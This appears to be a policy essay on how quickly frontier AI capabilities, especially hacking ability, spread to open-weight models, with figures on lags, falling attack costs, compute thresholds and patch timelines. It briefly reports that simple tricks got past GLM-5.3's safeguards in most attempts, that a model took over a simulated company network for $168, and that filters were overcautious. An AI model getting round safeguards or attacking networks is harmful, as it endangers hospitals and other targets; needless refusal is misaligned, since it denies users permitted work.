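Demand for general agents is strong. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Investors valued Anthropic, whose main products are general models, at $965 billion in May, according to Bove.

General models have also begun to beat specialised models in their own fields. Goldfeder and colleagues use protein folding as their main example of the value of specialisation. But in one of Anthropic's tests, its Mythos-class models outperformed dedicated protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its models for this task. Anthropic chose the test, which covers one fairly simple property of a simple virus.

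The work still involved specialised software. In a drug-design study, Mythos 5 chose and ran existing protein-design tools, which a scientist would normally do. In a genomics project, it trained a small model that outperformed a model 100 times larger published in *Science*. Fable's safeguards also depend on smaller AI systems that only detect dangerous requests, and Waymo sells a specialised service directly to the public.

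These examples support Gwern's view of who will coordinate the work and his opponents' view of how to do many of the individual steps. This combination complicates domain restrictions because a regulator could limit a protein-design tool fairly easily, but the general agent that runs it can also write code and use other tools.

### What holds boundaries in place

Liability would change the behaviour of company B in the example, which released its model because it ignored most of the harm. If courts made B pay for half of the $200 million in harm, releasing the model would earn it $50 million and cost it $100 million, so it would wait. This works only if victims can trace the harm. Everyone knew whose car had dragged the woman in San Francisco, but a hospital may never learn which model its attackers used. Penalties also have to be large enough to deter companies. Cruise's fine was trivial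 next to what General Motors had spent on the company, and losing its permit did far more damage.

Insurers can reinforce a boundary by charging more for risky uses or refusing to cover them. They do this best when they have a record of similar claims, as Swiss Re did when it compared Waymo with human drivers. A general model is harder to price, partly because one flaw could lead to claims from thousands of customers on the same day. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a 2023 breach of Microsoft's cloud email service, which they think may have endangered all the company's customers. Gwern also lists fear of such linked failures among the things that might slow or stop the adoption of agents.

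Customers are cautious mainly about their own losses. In 2012 faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour, which is a good reason for a bank to keep people in charge of its trades. Yet Gwern argues that a high-frequency trading firm could not stay profitable with many people involved in its trades. When the danger falls on strangers, customers may even push for a looser boundary. Anthropic expected Fable's overcautious filters to frustrate users, and promised on launch day to narrow them as quickly as it could.

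Public opinion could protect those strangers. Amodei said, according to Fortune, that some people see AI regulation as a way for large companies to capture the rules, while others see it as a limit on corporate power that helps ordinary people. He thought both views were too simple. Criticism from a smaller group may also matter. Nolan notes that Anthropic announced its November delay amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies. But public attention usually follows a visible accident and then fades, so it has the most effect where officials already have the power to act. California's DMV, for example, suspended Cruise about three weeks after the crash under an existing permit system.

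## How quickly the same capability appears outside the boundary

Even if a regulator could suspend an AI model, as California can suspend a robotaxi service, it couldn't stop an attacker from using an equivalent model made elsewhere. How long a boundary around a model protects people therefore depends on how soon an equivalent becomes available outside it.

### Routes to an equivalent

Rivals often reach the same capability independently, because they use similar methods and chips and hire from one another. Others get it through an open-weight release, distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) or theft. Theft can be very quick. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the leading open models at about a terabyte, which a thief could copy over a one-gigabit office connection in a little over two hours.

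In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue that better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given standard, so more developers can afford it. The same improvements let the richest developers get more from their larger budgets, so they still tend to reach new capabilities first.

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train and the cost halves every year. A laboratory with $100 million can train it now, and one with $25 million can train it in two years. By then the first laboratory can buy four times as much training with the same budget, and has probably moved on to something more dangerous. A boundary around the leader's model can delay the spread of each new capability, but can't keep it scarce once many other laboratories can afford to train it themselves.

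### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each open-weight model, he found the first day when a commercially available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

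A model's lag grows by one day each day after its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. The lags at release show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

Raschka counts from the day a closed model goes on public sale, which understates a confined model's lead. For example, Ergo matched Claude Fable 5, but Anthropic's partners had already been using Mythos Preview for nine weeks when Fable 5 went on sale. If Mythos Preview would have scored as well as Fable 5, Ergo was almost eight months behind Mythos Preview.

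Other researchers have measured the gap differently. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks and several simulated networks to attack. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a second index from Epoch AI, built from about fifteen benchmarks. These mostly test whether a model can write exploits, the code that takes advantage of a flaw.

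| What the researchers compared | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average from January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
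| Cybersecurity, models released up to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Lee and Barry |

The difference between results on public and private questions is a reason to distrust the shortest figures. Developers can train on published questions, on purpose or by accident, so a model may score higher on them than its ability warrants.

A model can also be close to the leaders overall and far behind in one skill. Kimi K3 was about three months behind on Raschka's measure. But when British and American government testers assessed its hacking ability in July, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The cyber figures are therefore the better guide to how long a restriction on a hacking model will last.

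How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the task. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well on short tasks as closed models released four months before it. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI puts more weight on the short tasks because it has many more of them. It had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models of early and mid-2025, so the lag in hacking seems to have shrunk.

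### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had a comparable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on general sale by 9 July, sooner than Anthropic had predicted.

In August, Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, initially only to selected security partners. In Z.ai's own tests, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the model beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and trailed only those two at exploiting them. Z.ai ended the restriction by releasing the weights the same month, according to the timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026).

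Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 and concluded, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that the models the company had been trying to prepare defenders for "have now arrived". Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in tests of writing exploits.

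Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a motive to stress the dangers of Z.ai's models. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability.

Less than five months passed between the launch of Mythos Preview and the release of a downloadable model that came close to it. Anthropic forecast that many companies would have such models, and only a few do so far. This makes little difference to defenders, because a single open release is available to every attacker.

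It is less clear how much harm the release did. Early in October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", because little seemed to have changed in the month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Later in October people disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab, that the period became known as "Black October".

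In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view, though nervously, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for the expensive repairs ahead. The wave of disclosures is ambiguous evidence because it includes flaws that defenders found and reported, so it doesn't show how many attacks GLM-5.3 made possible.

### Distillation and the use of Chinese models

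Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026) reports that on 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. According to an American official cited in Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

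This disagreement matters because an access restriction makes distillation harder but does nothing to prevent independent development. A company that serves only 200 vetted organisations gives outsiders few answers to copy. The release of GLM-5.3 isn't enough evidence to tell which side is right. Z.ai presumably could not query Mythos Preview, which suggests that its engineers made much of their progress without copying that model's answers. But Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were on general sale for weeks before GLM-5.3 came out, and outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai trained on their answers.

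Many American companies now depend on the Chinese models that result. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large firms were adopting them because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). AISI notes that a company can also run an open-weight model, unlike a hosted one, without sending its data to the developer, and that the developer can't change or withdraw the model.

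The two chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the Chinese models later would take years. They want to ban these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. A ban would protect the government from hidden faults in the Chinese models, but a criminal could still download one. More American open models would reduce dependence on China but also give attackers more substitutes.

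### What happens to a $168 attack

In December AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network at a median cost of $168. To estimate what the same attack might cost later, one can use the trend measured by Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. This gives:

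cost after *t* years = $168 ÷ 13^*t*

The attack would cost about $13 per company in one year and $1 in two. Trying it on 1,000 companies would cost a gang $168,000 today but about $1,000 in two years.

The example assumes that hacking gets cheaper as fast as the mathematics, science and games in those benchmarks. AISI's prices partly support this. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, while Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, cost $15.17. If prices fell that much every four months, they would fall about 15-fold a year. But this estimate comes from one pair of models on tasks that were easy for both.

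It also assumes that prices fall at a steady rate. Roodman and Bye found that they fall fastest when a level of performance is new, at about 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that prices usually fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At fivefold a year, the $168 attack would still cost about $34 after one year and $7 after two.

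The starting figure also comes from favourable conditions. AISI tested the model with its safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the model extra access at the start. A criminal can't buy access to GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and would have to wait for an open-weight equivalent. The same fall in price also lets a hospital test its own network more often.

### What happens to a fixed computing threshold

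Training costs determine who can build a model. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability about sixfold a year. If a model takes 10^26 operations to train today, the formula is:

operations needed after *t* years = 10^26 ÷ 6^*t*

Barnett cites estimates of this rate ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table shows what each rate would mean for Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty, which would ban training runs above 10^24 operations.

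| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | After three years | Time until the run falls below 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 1.1 years |

At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the largest cluster that would escape monitoring, 16 H100 chips, would take almost 200 years to perform 10^26 operations. If training became six times more efficient each year, then after three years the same cluster could match a model trained with 10^26 operations today in about 11 months. A fixed threshold would then no longer prevent that capability from being developed outside monitoring, even if it were fully enforced.

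These figures assume that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, that the new methods reach everyone, and that they work on small clusters. The treaty would ban the research behind these improvements, so the rate should fall if the ban worked. Leading developers also keep some of their best methods secret, which slows the spread even without a treaty.

### How governments could lose the means to restrain AI

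Barnett, who works at the same institute as Scher, asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI later, and how hard each would be to undo. Governments could reduce AI companies' political influence or persuade a rival to admit inspectors, but tracking down chips would be difficult once they had spread to many small owners. He rates better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make everyone forget a method or retrieve every copy of a model.

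He also explains why governments should act before training rather than after it. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors who watch large data centres could therefore detect the training but miss most of the use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less before. Even a developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to another country that no copies remained.

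Barnett wants governments to act now in ways that would not halt AI development. They could require new chips to report their location, steer small customers towards renting chips over the internet, keep chipmaking equipment in countries likely to accept inspections, and make developers disclose what their models can do.

His argument has a weak point, which he partly acknowledges. He advises acting early because nobody can tell in advance which chip sale or algorithm will make restraint impossible. But the same advice would apply in any year, and it offers no way to judge how much loss is worth accepting, such as the loss to a university that has to rent chips it would rather own.

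It may also be too late to rely only on preventing new training, which would be the easiest course. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help people build a directly harmful one. Anthropic expects its future models to double the speed of AI progress. If such models meet Barnett's definition, governments would have to monitor how people run them as well as prevent new training, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

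### Using the delay to adapt

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that permanently stopping a capability from spreading would take increasingly intrusive control, because more people can afford to build it every year. There is still a delay between a capability's first appearance at a leading laboratory and its wide availability. Toner calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments and companies to use it to make society harder to harm.

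Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* is more critical of restrictions, arguing that nobody can now keep these abilities from malicious users. That is right in the long run, but the debate still matters for defenders who can use a few months' delay to make repairs.

Whether the delay is long enough depends on how fast people can fix software. Suppose a restricted model finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use, and people confirm and report it within 30 days. If a slow maintainer takes the customary 90 days to publish a fix and a hospital takes another 60 to test and install it, the hospital is safe after 180 days. A six-month lag would just cover this, but a three-month lag would not, and neither would the lag of less than five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. If the maintainer and the hospital each take two weeks instead, the hospital is safe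 after 58 days, which is well within all of the measured lags.

Attackers can also learn from the fixes. Firefox's developers work in public, so a security fix can be visible in the code before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. One attack let a website take files from visitors' computers, though a criminal would still have to lure people to the site. Maintainers can respond by shipping fixes sooner after writing them.

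Some repairs protect against flaws that nobody has found yet. Anthropic suggests using models to rebuild old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent a common class of programming error. Its partners already use Mythos Preview to check new code before release. This work stays useful after attackers have an equivalent model, whereas patching one flaw does not fix the others.

Hospitals and power companies run some equipment for decades, and its makers may no longer exist to update it. Replacing such equipment would take years, but none of the measured lags is longer than ten months.
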